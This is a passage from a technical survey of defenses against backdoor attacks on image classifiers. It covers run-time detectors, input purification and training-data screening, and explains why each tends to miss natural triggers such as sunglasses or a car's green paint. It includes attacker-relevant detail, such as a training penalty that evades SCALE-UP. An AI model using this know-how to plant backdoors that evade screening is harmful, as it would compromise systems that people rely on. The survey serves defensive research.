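| | Bandana | 5% | 39% |
| | Dot stickers | 5% | 34% |
| | Filled-in tattoo | 5% | 21% |
| | Outlined tattoo | 5% | 11% |
| Sarkar and colleagues | Slightly open mouth | 1% | 30% |
| | Arched eyebrows | 1% | 20% |
| | Narrowed eyes | 1% | 20% |
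| | Real smile | 1% | 0% |
| | Any of four face filters | 1% | 0% |
| Wu and colleagues | Traffic sign turned by 45° or 90° | 10% | 10% |
| | Face turned by 45° | 10% | 2% |
| | Face turned by 90° | 10% | 0% |

A detector that flagged pictures at random would flag the same share of triggered and clean pictures, so the last two columns would match. By that standard, STRIP has some ability to detect worn objects. Its Youden's J ranges from 0.06 for the outlined tattoo to 0.36 for sunglasses, but even in the best case more than half of the attacks go undetected. The results also depend heavily on which person is the target. For sunglasses, the standard deviation across the ten targets is 24 percentage points.

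Each expression had ten test photographs, so 30% is three pictures. STRIP's failure on rotated signs may come partly from a weak backdoor, because the attack worked on only 62 to 65% of signs at this level of poisoning. A weak backdoor doesn't explain the failure on faces, where the attack succeeded about 95% of the time and STRIP caught almost nothing.

According to Wenger and colleagues, STRIP misses physical triggers because they fade when blended with another picture, whereas digital patterns with intense pixels remain distinct. This can't be the whole explanation, since STRIP detected a patch at 10% opacity. Consistency probably matters too, because a digital overlay puts the same values on the same pixels in every training picture, so the network can learn to respond to a faint trace of it. Sunglasses shift and tilt with the head, so the network has to learn a broader feature, which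 blending in a second face can disrupt more easily.

The trigger's position may matter too. *MISA* (2021), which proposes another run-time defense, reports that STRIP also fails to detect some triggers stamped on traffic signs. When the trigger covered the main part of the picture, entropy could be higher than for clean pictures, whereas STRIP relies on it being lower. Worn objects are in this position, because blending in a second face puts its eyes, nose and mouth in the same place.

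Wu and colleagues found the same reversal with rotated faces, which had higher entropy than upright ones. They suggest that blending a rotated face with an upright picture destroys the features of rotation. A defender could catch these faces by flagging high entropy instead of low, but would need to know in advance whether the trigger raises or lowers entropy.

### Triggers that need their victim class

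STRIP assumes that the trigger works on whatever it is mixed with. A backdoor limited to certain classes breaks this assumption even when its trigger is a patch, and Gao and colleagues place such attacks outside the scope of their method. They still tested STRIP on a CIFAR-10 network in which a patch turned pictures of seven classes into "horse". The patch worked on 98% of pictures from those classes but on only 20% of ships and 12% of trucks. Triggered pictures still tended to have lower entropy than clean ones. A defender with some triggered examples could have used this difference to detect the attack, but the usual threshold, set on clean pictures alone, was not reliable.

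The green car backdoor of Sun and colleagues affects only cars, one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. If STRIP draws its clean pictures evenly from CIFAR-10, nine out of ten blends mix the green car with something that is not a car, and the network has to detect both "car" and "green" in the mixture to answer "frog". Blending with another car can also remove the green. An equal mix of green paint with RGB values (0.1, 0.5, 0.1) and red paint with values (0.7, 0.1, 0.1) gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.1), which is brown.

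More fundamentally, STRIP flags an input only if its prediction is more stable than ordinary predictions. When a blend leaves a red car recognisable, the network predicts "car", and when a blend leaves a green car recognisable and green, it predicts "frog". If the colour survives about as often as the shape, both pictures have about the same entropy and no threshold separates them. If the colour is lost more easily, the green car has higher entropy and is even less likely to be flagged. Sun and colleagues did not test STRIP, so this prediction remains untested on their networks, but it agrees with the results for smiles and rotated faces.

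### SCALE-UP: multiplying the pixel values

STRIP needs the network's probabilities, which a commercial service may not reveal. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, designed a test that needs only the predicted label. It multiplies every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, cuts off anything above 1, and counts how often the label stays the same:

SPC(x) = (number of factors n for which C(n·x) = C(x)) / 5

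C(x) is the label of the original picture, and SPC stands for scaled prediction consistency. SCALE-UP flags the picture if its SPC score exceeds a threshold. Some classes are more stable than others, so a second version corrects for this using a few clean pictures of each class.

Multiplying the pixel values leaves a black and white patch unchanged, because white pixels are cut off at 1 and black pixels stay at 0. A grey of 0.3 becomes 0.9 at the first factor and pure white at the second, and much of the surrounding picture washes out. Guo and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the effect, assuming that the attacker made the triggered picture with the patch formula.

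Detection is measured here by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random triggered picture as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. On CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP and STRIP scored about the same for a patch (0.97 and 0.99), but for a slight warp SCALE-UP scored 0.92 and STRIP scored 0.48. The warp result shows that SCALE-UP can detect triggers that STRIP misses, although Berta and colleagues consider the two methods similar enough to use only SCALE-UP as a baseline for their own detector.

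None of the six attacks in the SCALE-UP experiments uses a semantic trigger. One is called a "physical" attack, but its trigger is a patch whose place and appearance may change between training and use. The formula still allows some predictions for natural features:

- **Dark sunglasses** could be easier to detect than with STRIP. At a factor of 3, lenses of 0.05 rise only to 0.15 while skin of 0.6 turns white, so the lenses stand out more than before.
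- **Green paint** of (0.1, 0.5, 0.1) becomes (0.3, 1, 0.3) at a factor of 3, which is still green, but it is pure white at 11. The colour disappears along with the rest of the car.
- **Poor lighting** is the trigger in one of Sun and colleagues' hand sign networks, which reads a badly lit Z as an L. Multiplying the pixel values brightens the picture and so removes the trigger. If the label then returns to Z, SCALE-UP counts the change as a sign that the picture is clean.

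An attacker who knows about SCALE-UP can also train a backdoor to evade it. Guo and colleagues added a penalty that trained the network to give brightened triggered pictures their correct labels, and SCALE-UP's AUROC dropped to 0.47. However, a small amount of random noise disabled the resulting backdoor.

### Randomised smoothing: averaging over noise

Randomised smoothing uses noise on purpose. Researchers developed it to protect networks from tiny pixel changes computed to fool them. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture and averages the network's predictions:

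p̄(x) = (1/N) Σₙ p(x + εₙ)

Here εₙ is fresh noise for each copy and p is the network's list of class probabilities. The method replaces the original prediction with the average rather than flagging inputs, in the hope that noise disrupts the trigger but leaves the object recognisable. To work as a backdoor defense, smoothing therefore needs the trigger to be more fragile than ordinary content, whereas STRIP and SCALE-UP need it to be more robust.

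Noise barely changes the average colour of a large area. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 at each pixel, the average colour over k pixels shifts by only about 0.25/√k. For paint that covers 256 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture, the shift is about 0.016, while the green values of red and green paint differ by 0.4, so a green car still looks green in every noisy copy.

Sun and colleagues tested smoothing on their 14 backdoored networks. On average, attack success fell by less than six percentage points, from 97% to about 92%. It did not change in six networks: both green car networks, both hand sign networks with lighting as the trigger, and both Caltech-101 networks. The table shows the largest reductions.

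| Trigger | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaid shirt | 98% | 77% | −14 points |
| Car in front of a striped wall (smaller network) | 100% | 83% | −0.1 points |
| Digit 8 on a blue background | 98% | 85% | −1 point |
| T-shirt with horizontal stripes | 94% | 83% | −9 points |

Three of these four triggers are stripes or checks, fine patterns that noise can plausibly obscure, but for the two kinds of clothing the noise also considerably reduced accuracy on clean pictures. The car results seem to rest on very few photographs, since success rates change in steps of one seventh in the green car networks and one sixth in those for the striped wall, which suggests seven and six test pictures. If so, the apparent gain for the striped wall comes from a single photograph. Smoothing made no difference to the same trigger on the larger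 network.

Sarkar and colleagues ran a similar experiment on faces, as a first step towards a defense that takes a majority vote over noisy copies. For each trigger, they chose the noise that restored the correct label for the most triggered pictures. When the trigger was a real expression, noise corrected at most 20% of the pictures, and accuracy on clean faces fell to 26% or less. Noise worked better when the trigger was a filter. It corrected every picture with the young-age filter, perhaps because that filter smooths the skin and noise restores some roughness, but accuracy on clean faces fell from 93% to 54%.

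In Wenger and colleagues' networks, sunglasses and bandanas also continued to trigger the backdoor under blur, compression and noise, even at levels that noticeably reduced accuracy on clean faces. This rules out smoothing as a remedy, but a test like STRIP might detect these two objects better if it disturbed pictures with noise or blur instead of a second face and flagged those whose label did not change. The test would probably work less well for the smaller objects, since attack success and clean accuracy declined together for some of them.

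### Newer detectors

Some recent detectors combine both assumptions. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) introduces TRACE, which protects networks that locate and label several objects in one picture. TRACE changes the background and the foreground separately. It treats detections as suspicious if they are unusually stable when the background changes or unusually unstable when the foreground changes. The paper illustrates the attacks with a fixed pattern as the trigger.

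This design would probably have trouble with attributes. If the trigger is grass behind a kangaroo, replacing the background removes the trigger, and the prediction changes as it might for a clean image. If the trigger is a car's paint, replacing the background leaves it in place.

*STEP* (2026) applies the same two-sided idea to sound, using some disturbances that destroy a recording's content and others that preserve it. In its speaker recognition experiments, STRIP detected both an added natural sound and an artificial tone with an AUROC of 100%. A natural trigger can thus be easy to detect if it is separate from the rest of the input and overrides it. SCALE-UP scored 50% on all seven attacks in the same test, because making a recording louder does not strengthen a trigger the way brightening a picture can.

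People may set off a backdoor with a natural trigger without knowing that it exists, so an alarm does not prove that someone intended an attack. *FIDA* (2026), a study of attacks on face analysis, points out that glasses, make-up and facial hair are common and that their frequency varies with age, gender expression and culture. A detector that treated glasses as suspicious would raise false alarms more often for some groups than for others, so *FIDA* recommends looking for abnormal behaviour in the model instead. Run-time tests do this in principle, but a threshold set on all clean pictures together can still produce different false alarm rates for different groups, so a defender would have to measure the rate for each group.

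## Removing the trigger from the input

Input purification alters a suspicious picture to recover its correct label, so that the network labels a photograph of a dog "dog" with or without the trigger. Only flagging the picture would leave the defender without a label. Most purification methods need only the network's predicted labels, so a customer can use them with a commercial service that keeps its weights secret.

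Purifiers follow two designs. Whole-image purification disturbs the entire picture, for example by blurring it, and often uses a generative model to restore a natural-looking photograph. Local purification finds a suspicious region and fills it in. In both designs, the restoring model must reproduce meaningful content so that the network can still recognise the subject. If the trigger is itself meaningful content, such as a car's green paint, a faithful restoration reproduces the trigger too.

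### Disturbing and restoring the whole picture

ShrinkPad, the simplest of these methods, shrinks the picture and pads it back to its original size at a random position. For example, it might shrink a 32 × 32 pixel CIFAR-10 picture to 28 × 28 and fill the rest with black. This can disable a patch that the network has learned at one size and position. A green car can still activate the backdoor because it only becomes slightly smaller, and the training data included green cars of many sizes.

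ShrinkPad does not repair the damage it causes, so the network also makes more mistakes on clean pictures. Shi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*, added a repair step that uses a diffusion model. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from pictures. When it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, it produces a new picture that resembles its training data. Their method, ZIP, works as follows:

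1. Blur the incoming picture by replacing each small block of pixels with its average.
2. Start a second picture from random noise and let the diffusion model estimate how much of it is noise.
3. Replace the coarse content of this second picture with that of the blurred input, and keep the fine detail from the diffusion model.
4. Remove a little noise and repeat steps 2 and 3 until none is left.
5. Classify the result.

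The formula for the third step is

x̂ₜ = √ᾱₜ A†xᴬ + (I − A†A)xₜ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) A†A εₜ

Here xₜ is the second picture at step t, A is the blur, A† enlarges a blurred picture back to full size, and xᴬ is the blurred input. ᾱₜ rises towards 1 as the noise disappears. The first term supplies the coarse content and the second supplies the fine detail. The third adds the amount of noise that belongs to this step, using the estimate εₜ. In the full method, later steps depend less on the blurred input and more on the diffusion model.

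On CIFAR-10, ZIP reduced the success rate of a patch attack from 100% to 5.5%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 82% to 79%. Stronger blurring removes more of some triggers but lowers accuracy further. For a blended pattern on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, averaging over 2 × 2 pixel blocks left attack success at 26% and clean accuracy at 84%. Averaging over 8 × 8 blocks lowered these to 8% and 71%.

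### Why green paint survives the blur

Shi and colleagues also derive what the purified picture contains:

x̂₀ = x₀ + A†Ap + δ

where x₀ is the ideal clean picture, p is the trigger, and δ is an error that disappears when the picture is blurred. The middle term is the trigger after blurring and enlarging. ZIP therefore works to the extent that blurring destroys the trigger.

If neighbouring pixels in a patch are alternately 0.4 brighter and 0.4 darker than the original picture, the average change over each 2 × 2 block is 0, so A†Ap is 0 and the patch disappears.

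If an attacker had made the green car by repainting a red one, changing its colour from (0.7, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.5, 0.1), the trigger p would be a change of (−0.6, +0.4, 0) at every painted pixel. Averaging identical values returns the same value, so A†Ap equals p everywhere except at the edges of the paint. The formula gives x₀ + p + δ, a green car with some new detail. A real photograph of a green car has no red original, but blurring preserves its colour for the same reason.

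The derivation assumes the trigger is small compared with the image, mostly fine detail, and unlike anything in natural images. Green paint can cover a quarter of an image, is smooth, and appears in ordinary photographs, so the diffusion model has learned to generate it.

On CIFAR-10, ZIP uses both a blurred and a greyscale version of the image. It computes one estimate from each version and averages the two at every step. The blurred version still contains the car's colour and pulls the average towards green, so the colour would probably survive this too.

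Grey conversion alone might defeat this trigger. Red and green paint become similar dark greys, at 0.30 and 0.23, and a diffusion model recolouring the picture would more likely produce a common car colour than green. Nobody has reported testing this on a green car. When Shi and colleagues used grey conversion alone on Imagenette, it reduced the success rate of a patch attack to 11% but left that of a blended pattern at 99%. Accuracy on clean pictures in the patch test was 71%, compared with 84% for a mild blur. Grey conversion would not remove a striped shirt or a grass background, so the defender would have to know in advance that the trigger was a colour.

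Even patches can survive blurring if they are large. *Lite-BD* (2026) reports that a CIFAR-10 patch attack still succeeded 100% of the time after ZIP. Another comparison, which used a 2 × 2 pixel patch, found a success rate of 0.9%. Trigger size may explain part of this gap, since a third study measured 5.6% with 3 × 3 patches and 39% with 7 × 7 patches. *BDFirewall* (2025) attributes ZIP's failures to treating every picture the same way, whatever the trigger.

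### Describing the picture before blurring it

Two other whole-image methods purify more selectively. SampDetox adds weak noise, removes it with a diffusion model, uses a measure of visual similarity to locate visible triggers, and then applies stronger noise to those places. Weak noise barely changes the average colour of a car, as the tests of randomised smoothing showed, so if the diffusion model restored a green car faithfully, SampDetox would not apply the stronger noise to it. DataElixir uses predicted labels to decide which pictures need purification and leaves the others unchanged. This protects clean pictures, but any trigger that its detector misses remains fully active.

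Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *SemPurify*, tackled a different weakness of ZIP, the loss of detail in restoration. Their method records what the picture shows before blurring it:

1. An image-tagging model computes a list of numbers that represents the picture's visual content, called an embedding (Sₑ), and a set of words such as "church" and "sky" (Sₜ).
2. A transformation such as blurring produces a damaged picture, x⁺.
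3. A text-to-image diffusion model starts from noise and rebuilds the picture, guided by x⁺, Sₑ and Sₜ.
4. The network classifies the rebuilt picture.

Each step of the rebuilding follows

zₜ₋₁ = D(zₜ, t, x⁺, Sₑ, Sₜ) + σₜεₜ

where zₜ is a compressed version of the picture at step t, D is the denoising network, and σₜεₜ is a small amount of fresh noise.

When the trigger is a patch, the description is harmless. In an example by Yu and colleagues, a patch makes a backdoored network label a church "dog", but the tagging model does not suggest a dog and returns nearly the same words with and without the patch.

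A green car works differently as a trigger because the description comes from the undamaged picture and can include it. The embedding would probably encode the colour, and the tags might include "green" as well as "car". Even if the blur destroyed the colour, SemPurify could restore it. The same applies to sunglasses, which an image tagger should recognise easily.

One experiment supports this concern, although its trigger was a faint cartoon and not a natural feature. When only the embedding guided SemPurify, the attack still succeeded 7.0% of the time on Imagenette, and the network classified 73% of clean pictures correctly. With only the tags, attack success fell to 0.3%, but clean accuracy also fell, to 57%. With both, attack success was 6.1% and clean accuracy was 79%. The embedding evidently preserved more of the picture, including more of the trigger.

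### Filling in a suspicious region

Local purification leaves most of the image unchanged, so it avoids much of the damage that blurring causes. The difficulty is deciding which region to replace.

Februus, an early method from 2020, uses GradCAM to find the parts of a picture that contribute most to the predicted label, then removes them and fills the gap with a generative network. If a patch causes the prediction, this removes the patch. On a clean picture, however, the most influential region is usually the subject.

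*Mask and Restore* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2023) tested Februus on face recognition, with small patches and icons as triggers. After purification, the network recognised about 90% of triggered faces, but its accuracy on clean faces fell from 95.5% to 65.5%. If the trigger were a green car, GradCAM would probably mark the car, and Februus would then delete the object the network is supposed to recognise.

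Their own method, BDMAE, uses a masked autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct hidden parts of a picture. It has four stages:

1. Divide the picture into 14 × 14 squares, hide a random 75% of them, and let the autoencoder fill them in. Repeat this 25 times with different squares hidden.
2. Score each square by how much its reconstruction differs from the original and how often hiding it changes the predicted label.
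3. Refine the scores over ten rounds, favouring squares next to each other, because a trigger usually forms a connected shape.
4. Replace the squares with the highest scores, up to 25% of the picture.

BDMAE relies on triggers being "irrelevant to the content", so that a reconstruction from the rest of the picture will not contain them. This works very well for small patches on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point and the network classified 91% of triggered pictures correctly. Clean accuracy fell further on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, from 82% to 70% with the larger of two autoencoders.

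Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, replaced the grid of squares with regions that follow the outlines of objects. Their method, TRIM, uses these steps:

1. A segmentation model divides the picture into regions, such as a dog, a collar or a patch of grass.
2. TRIM discards regions that cover more than 25% of the picture.
3. It fills in each remaining region separately, giving an altered picture x̃ᵢ for region i, and asks the network to classify it.
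4. It marks a region as suspicious if the label changes:

dᵢ = 1 if f(x̃ᵢ) ≠ f(x), and 0 otherwise

5. It combines the masks Mᵢ of all suspicious regions into one mask, M = ⋁ Mᵢ over the regions with dᵢ = 1, and fills in that area of the original picture:

x_purified = P(x, M)

The fill-in method, P, computes each missing pixel from its neighbours in small pictures. For larger ones, it uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to draw a plausible replacement. TRIM also stores features of the regions it has tested, so it can reuse a decision when a similar region appears later.

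The size limit is essential because removing the subject also changes the label. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy varied a ratio that controls how many candidate regions TRIM may purify. Raising it from 0.15 to 0.50 reduced clean accuracy from 78.5% to 38.2% and increased attack success from 3.6% to 12.1%.

### What local purification would do to a green car

Suppose a green car fills half of an image and its paint covers a quarter of the image. In BDMAE's grid of 196 squares, the paint occupies about 49, the maximum that BDMAE may replace. When BDMAE hides a random 75% of the squares, about 12 squares of green paint remain visible on average. The autoencoder can use them to reconstruct the rest of the car in green, so the reconstruction resembles the original and the paint gets a low score for visual difference.

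Hiding parts of the car might still change the label from "frog" to "car", which would raise the second score. But to remove the colour, BDMAE would have to choose nearly all the painted squares and little else. If it missed some, the green left next to the gap would guide the autoencoder towards filling it with green again.

TRIM's result depends on how large the car appears. A car that fills half of the picture exceeds the 25% limit, so TRIM never tests it as a whole. The segmentation step may also produce separate regions for a door or a bonnet, although TRIM drops many regions inside larger ones. If a door remains, the fill-in method will probably paint it green to match the pixels around it, so the label stays "frog" and TRIM detects nothing suspicious.

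If the car covers only a tenth of the picture, TRIM can replace it entirely, perhaps with empty road. The label then changes, so TRIM marks the car as suspicious. The attack fails because the network no longer returns "frog", but the purified picture contains no car, so the network can return "car" only by luck. Removing a small red car that isn't a trigger would also change the label, so TRIM cannot distinguish the two cars.

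Attack success alone would not reveal this problem, so studies of purification often report the share of triggered pictures that the network classifies correctly after purification. For an attribute trigger, this figure is more important than attack success.

### Results on faint cartoon overlays

Yu and colleagues made the most detailed comparison with a trigger that some papers call semantic. They blended a cartoon over each triggered picture at 10% strength, using Hello Kitty for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (German traffic signs) and a blue elephant for Imagenette.

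| Method | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Triggered pictures classified correctly, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, GTSRB | Attack success, Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 99.6% | 88.3% | 10.3% | 99.0% | 84.4% |
| ShrinkPad | 1.6% | 59.5% | 51.7% | 29.3% | 2.5% |
| BDMAE | 97.0% | 87.0% | 2.8% | 98.2% | 0.7% |
| ZIP | 1.2% | 77.3% | 75.8% | 11.6% | 15.8% |
| DataElixir | 0.9% | 88.3% | 68.1% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
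| SampDetox | 1.2% | 77.6% | 72.8% | 10.4% | 1.2% |
| SemPurify | 2.4% | 84.4% | 83.2% | 5.3% | 6.1% |

BDMAE fails on the first two collections because the cartoon covers every square, including those that the autoencoder sees, and BDMAE can replace only a quarter of the picture. Its 0.7% on Imagenette is harder to explain. The blue elephant may have left a large part of the picture almost unchanged, or the network may have relied on a small part of it. Even on Imagenette, the network classified only 43% of triggered pictures correctly after purification.

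The whole-image methods mostly succeed at removing the cartoon trigger. A diffusion model trained on photographs is unlikely to reproduce a faint cartoon spread over a photograph, because the overlay is not natural content even though the cartoon depicts something. After ZIP, the attack still succeeds more often on Imagenette than on CIFAR-10, perhaps because the cartoon's shapes cover more pixels in Imagenette images and survive the blur better.

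ShrinkPad lowers accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures by 29 percentage points, ZIP by 11 and SemPurify by 4. DataElixir doesn't lower it, but the network correctly classified only 34% of the triggered traffic signs that DataElixir had processed. With SemPurify the network classified 81% of those signs correctly, but its accuracy on clean signs fell by 6 points.

These results show that purification can often remove a faint overlay. They give little reason to expect it to remove green paint, which is easy to see and appears in ordinary photographs.

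### Results on objects edited into the scene

A more realistic test uses the VSSC attack of Wang, Chen and colleagues, whose triggers are objects edited into the image, such as the red flower. Blurring, compression and noise hardly weakened these triggers, even at levels that disabled most others. When the researchers printed triggered pictures of dogs and photographed the prints, the flower still triggered the backdoor 95% of the time, compared with 2% for a patch and 26% for a blended picture. The disturbances that whole-image purifiers apply first are therefore unlikely to remove such an object. The restoration that follows can also leave the flower in place, because a dog with a flower already looks like a natural photograph.

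Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested several defenses against VSSC on Imagenette, which they call ImageNet-10. One of them, FLARE, was developed to clean training data, so its result provides little evidence about purifying individual inputs.

| Method | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 91.6% | 84.2% |
| ShrinkPad | 58.9% | 68.5% |
| ZIP | 41.2% | 66.9% |
| FLARE | 35.6% | 80.2% |
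| TRIM | 5.1% | 78.7% |

TRIM is well suited to this trigger because an inserted flower is a separate region, usually smaller than the dog, and unrelated to the dog's breed. Removing the flower changes the label back without damaging the image of the dog. TRIM reduced clean accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, while ZIP reduced it by 17 and left an attack success rate eight times as high.

ZIP's result is weaker evidence that natural-looking objects defeat whole-image purification. In the same study, ZIP left 88% attack success for an ordinary blended trigger, whereas Shi and colleagues measured 8% and Yu and colleagues 5% for blended triggers on the same image collection. The attacks and settings may differ, but ZIP evidently performed poorly in these experiments for reasons unrelated to the trigger's meaning. The comparison also omits accuracy on purified VSSC pictures, so the 5.1% shows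 that the attacker's label disappeared but not how often the correct label returned.

Removing an object is also less useful when it covers part of the subject. TRIM could plausibly find a pair of sunglasses and replace them, but Stable Diffusion would have to generate the wearer's eyes, and the network would then use those eyes to identify the person. A bandana in a closely cropped photograph might exceed the 25% limit. The experiments on BDMAE, ZIP, SemPurify and TRIM used small patches and icons, blended patterns, warps and edited-in objects, but not the real accessories that Wenger and colleagues photographed on volunteers.

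TRIM's memory of earlier regions creates a further risk when the trigger is an everyday object. Once TRIM has stored a red flower as a trigger, it may remove similar flowers from clean pictures without testing them. How often this happens depends on the similarity required for a match. When Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy lowered that threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 in a test with a patch trigger, clean accuracy fell from 73% to 25%.

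Both designs can also be slow. In tests by Yu and colleagues, ZIP took about 1 second per picture, SemPurify half a second and SampDetox 12 seconds. TRIM needs around 7 seconds per Imagenette picture for the filling-in alone, although its stored decisions reduce that time as it processes more pictures.

### Triggers that are a property of the subject

None of these experiments used a trigger that is a property of the subject, such as a car's colour, and there appears to be no published result for purification against one. The nearest evidence is the test of randomised smoothing on Sun and colleagues' backdoored networks, where adding noise did not weaken either green car backdoor. Smoothing does not restore the image after adding noise, but if the car is still green at that point, restoration would not remove the colour.

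Removing a patch or a flower brings the picture closer to the original scene, but removing the trigger from a photograph of a green car means giving the car a colour it never had. A purifier that did this would score worse on the usual measures of image quality, which compare the purified picture with the input. It would also have to change the colour without any information that the colour is the trigger.

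Existing purification methods may still remove some attribute triggers. Blurring can turn fine stripes on a T-shirt into a uniform grey, and a diffusion model might then reconstruct the shirt as plain. The network could still recognise the T-shirt, because its class does not depend on the stripes. Purification can therefore remove an attribute when the disturbance destroys it, the restoration does not bring it back, and the correct label does not depend on it.

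Each attribute needs a different transformation to remove it. Blurring may remove stripes and greyscale conversion removes colour, but each leaves the other attribute intact. Neither changes whether a kangaroo stands on grass, and a hand sign in poor light would need its brightness corrected. A defender who does not know the trigger would have to remove colour, texture, lighting and background from every picture, which would also remove much of the information the network uses to classify clean pictures.

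## Screening the training data and checking labels

Developers who train a network on outside data have the attacker's examples in their training set, evidence that a customer with only the finished network lacks. For the green car backdoor, about 30 photographs of green cars are labeled "frog", alongside some 5,000 photographs of actual frogs. The developer only has to find the car photographs and remove them or correct their labels, without reconstructing the trigger. One approach is to look for images that the network processes differently from the rest of their class. Another is to check whether each label fits its picture.

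### Activation Clustering

A network can give two images the same label for different reasons. It labels an ordinary speed limit sign correctly because of the sign's own features. If an attacker adds stop signs with a Post-it note and the label "speed limit", the network learns to respond to the stop sign and the note together. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, expected this difference to be visible in the activations. Their method has five steps:

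1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Record the activations of the last hidden layer for every training image, and sort the images by label.
3. Compress each image's activations to ten numbers.
4. Split the images of each label into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres so that images lie as close as possible to the nearer one.
5. Decide whether either cluster consists of poisoned images.

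The last step is necessary because k-means returns two clusters even for a clean class. One clue is the clusters' relative size, since clean classes split between 50/50 and 70/30, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85/15. Another clue is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data.

The most reliable test was exclusionary reclassification. The defender trains a new network without the suspicious cluster and uses it to classify the removed images. If l images receive their original label and p images receive the most common other label, a ratio l/p below 1 indicates that the cluster is poisoned. In experiments on handwritten digits, the new network assigned 90 to 98% of the removed poisoned images to their true class.

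Clustering separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy on digits and 100% on traffic signs. It still worked when the target class was more varied, combining the digits 7, 8 and 9. The triggers were an inverted pixel pattern and a pasted Post-it note, and poisoned images made up at least 10% of the target class.

Thirty green cars among 5,000 frogs make up only 0.6% of the images, so k-means is much less likely to isolate them. Suppose the frogs' activations form a round cloud with standard deviation σ in every direction, and the cars form a tight group at distance d from its centre. Giving the cars their own cluster reduces the total squared distance to the cluster centres by about 30d², while splitting the frog cloud in half reduces it by about 3,200σ². K-means therefore isolates the cars only if d is greater than about 10σ. With 500 poisoned images, a distance of 3σ would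 be enough.

### Spectral Signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, gave each image an outlier score instead of splitting the class in two. They take all training images with one label and compute

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

where R(xᵢ) is the list of activations for image xᵢ in a late layer and R̄ is the average list for that label. The vector v is the top singular vector of the centred activations, which is the direction in which the images of this class vary most. If a group of poisoned images lies far from the rest, it stretches the class in its own direction. Then v points roughly towards the group, and the poisoned images get high scores.

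The defender chooses an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, removes 1.5 times that number from each class, starting with the highest scores, and retrains the network. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, adding images of cars with a brown pixel and the label "cat" raised the largest singular value of the cat class from 1,017 to 1,884. Simpler statistics, such as the length of the activation vector, did not separate poisoned images from clean ones well enough.

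Tran and colleagues tested single pixels and small X or L shapes as triggers. As few as 250 poisoned images, 5% of a class, made the network misclassify more than 90% of triggered images. After they removed suspected poisoned images and retrained the network, its error rate on triggered images was within one percentage point of a clean network's.

They also prove a condition under which this kind of score separates the groups:

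‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The left side is the squared distance between the average activations of clean and poisoned images, σ² is an upper bound on either group's variance in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class. If 5% of the class is poisoned, the averages must be at least 11σ apart. For 30 green cars among 5,030 images, they must be about 32σ apart. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still find poisoned images when the averages are closer.

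Both methods assume that poisoned images form a separate minority in feature space. Green cars relabelled as frogs might be separate from real frogs, since Chen and colleagues expect poisoned images to keep activations similar to those of their true class, and cars look little like frogs. The small number of relabelled cars is a more obvious obstacle to detection. Sun and colleagues assume a defender with no access to the training data, so their experiments do not show whether either method would detect these images.

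### Results on objects that people wear

Wenger and colleagues tested both methods on their face recognition data. The table shows the share of poisoned photographs each method found and the Pearson correlation between activations for clean and poisoned photographs. A correlation of 1 means that the same neurons respond strongly in both cases, in the same proportions.

| Object | Found by Spectral Signatures | Found by Activation Clustering | Correlation, last convolutional layer | Correlation, last fully connected layer |
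|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 44% | 43% | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Sunglasses | 41% | 47% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Outlined tattoo | 43% | 54% | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Filled-in tattoo | 44% | 48% | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| White tape | 41% | 41% | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Bandana | 45% | 42% | 0.67 | 0.48 |

Activation Clustering also had a false positive rate of 58 to 74%. It flagged a larger share of clean photographs than of poisoned ones, so picking photographs at random would have worked better.

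Wenger and colleagues attribute these failures to the overlap in activations. Unlike a digital patch, a real object may resemble features already in clean photographs, such as the eyeglasses three of the volunteers wore.

The overlap does not explain the detection rates very well. Sunglasses have the lowest correlations, yet Spectral Signatures found no more of the sunglasses images than of the white tape images. Correlation can also be high when activation patterns are easy to tell apart. If a trigger strongly activates one neuron in a hundred and leaves the others unchanged, the patterns with and without the trigger may remain highly correlated even though that neuron separates them perfectly. Wenger and colleagues give no correlation for a digital patch on the same faces, so it is unclear whether their range of 0.33 to 0.86 is unusual.

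The amount of poison may also explain the high false positive rates. The training set contained about 428 clean photographs, or 43 per person. To make poison 25% of the data, the attacker had to add about 143 photographs, all labeled as the target person. Poisoned photographs therefore outnumbered clean ones in the target class by more than three to one, so a method that treats the smaller group as the poison would flag the clean photographs.

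Removing the photographs that Spectral Signatures flagged, and then retraining, lowered attack success by less than two percentage points. If the method finds 44% of 143 poisoned photographs, about 80 remain. Even if it removed no clean photographs, those 80 would still make up 16% of the data, and Wenger and colleagues found that 15 to 25% was enough for a strong attack. A screening method has to find nearly all the poisoned photographs to have much effect on an attack of this size.

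### When an attack looks like ordinary data

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, by Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, raises a more basic objection to searching for outliers. They pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and kept the correct label, "cat". Adding a hat to a picture of another class then pushed the network towards predicting "cat". The altered pictures were at least somewhat realistic, and better editing could make them look like ordinary photographs.

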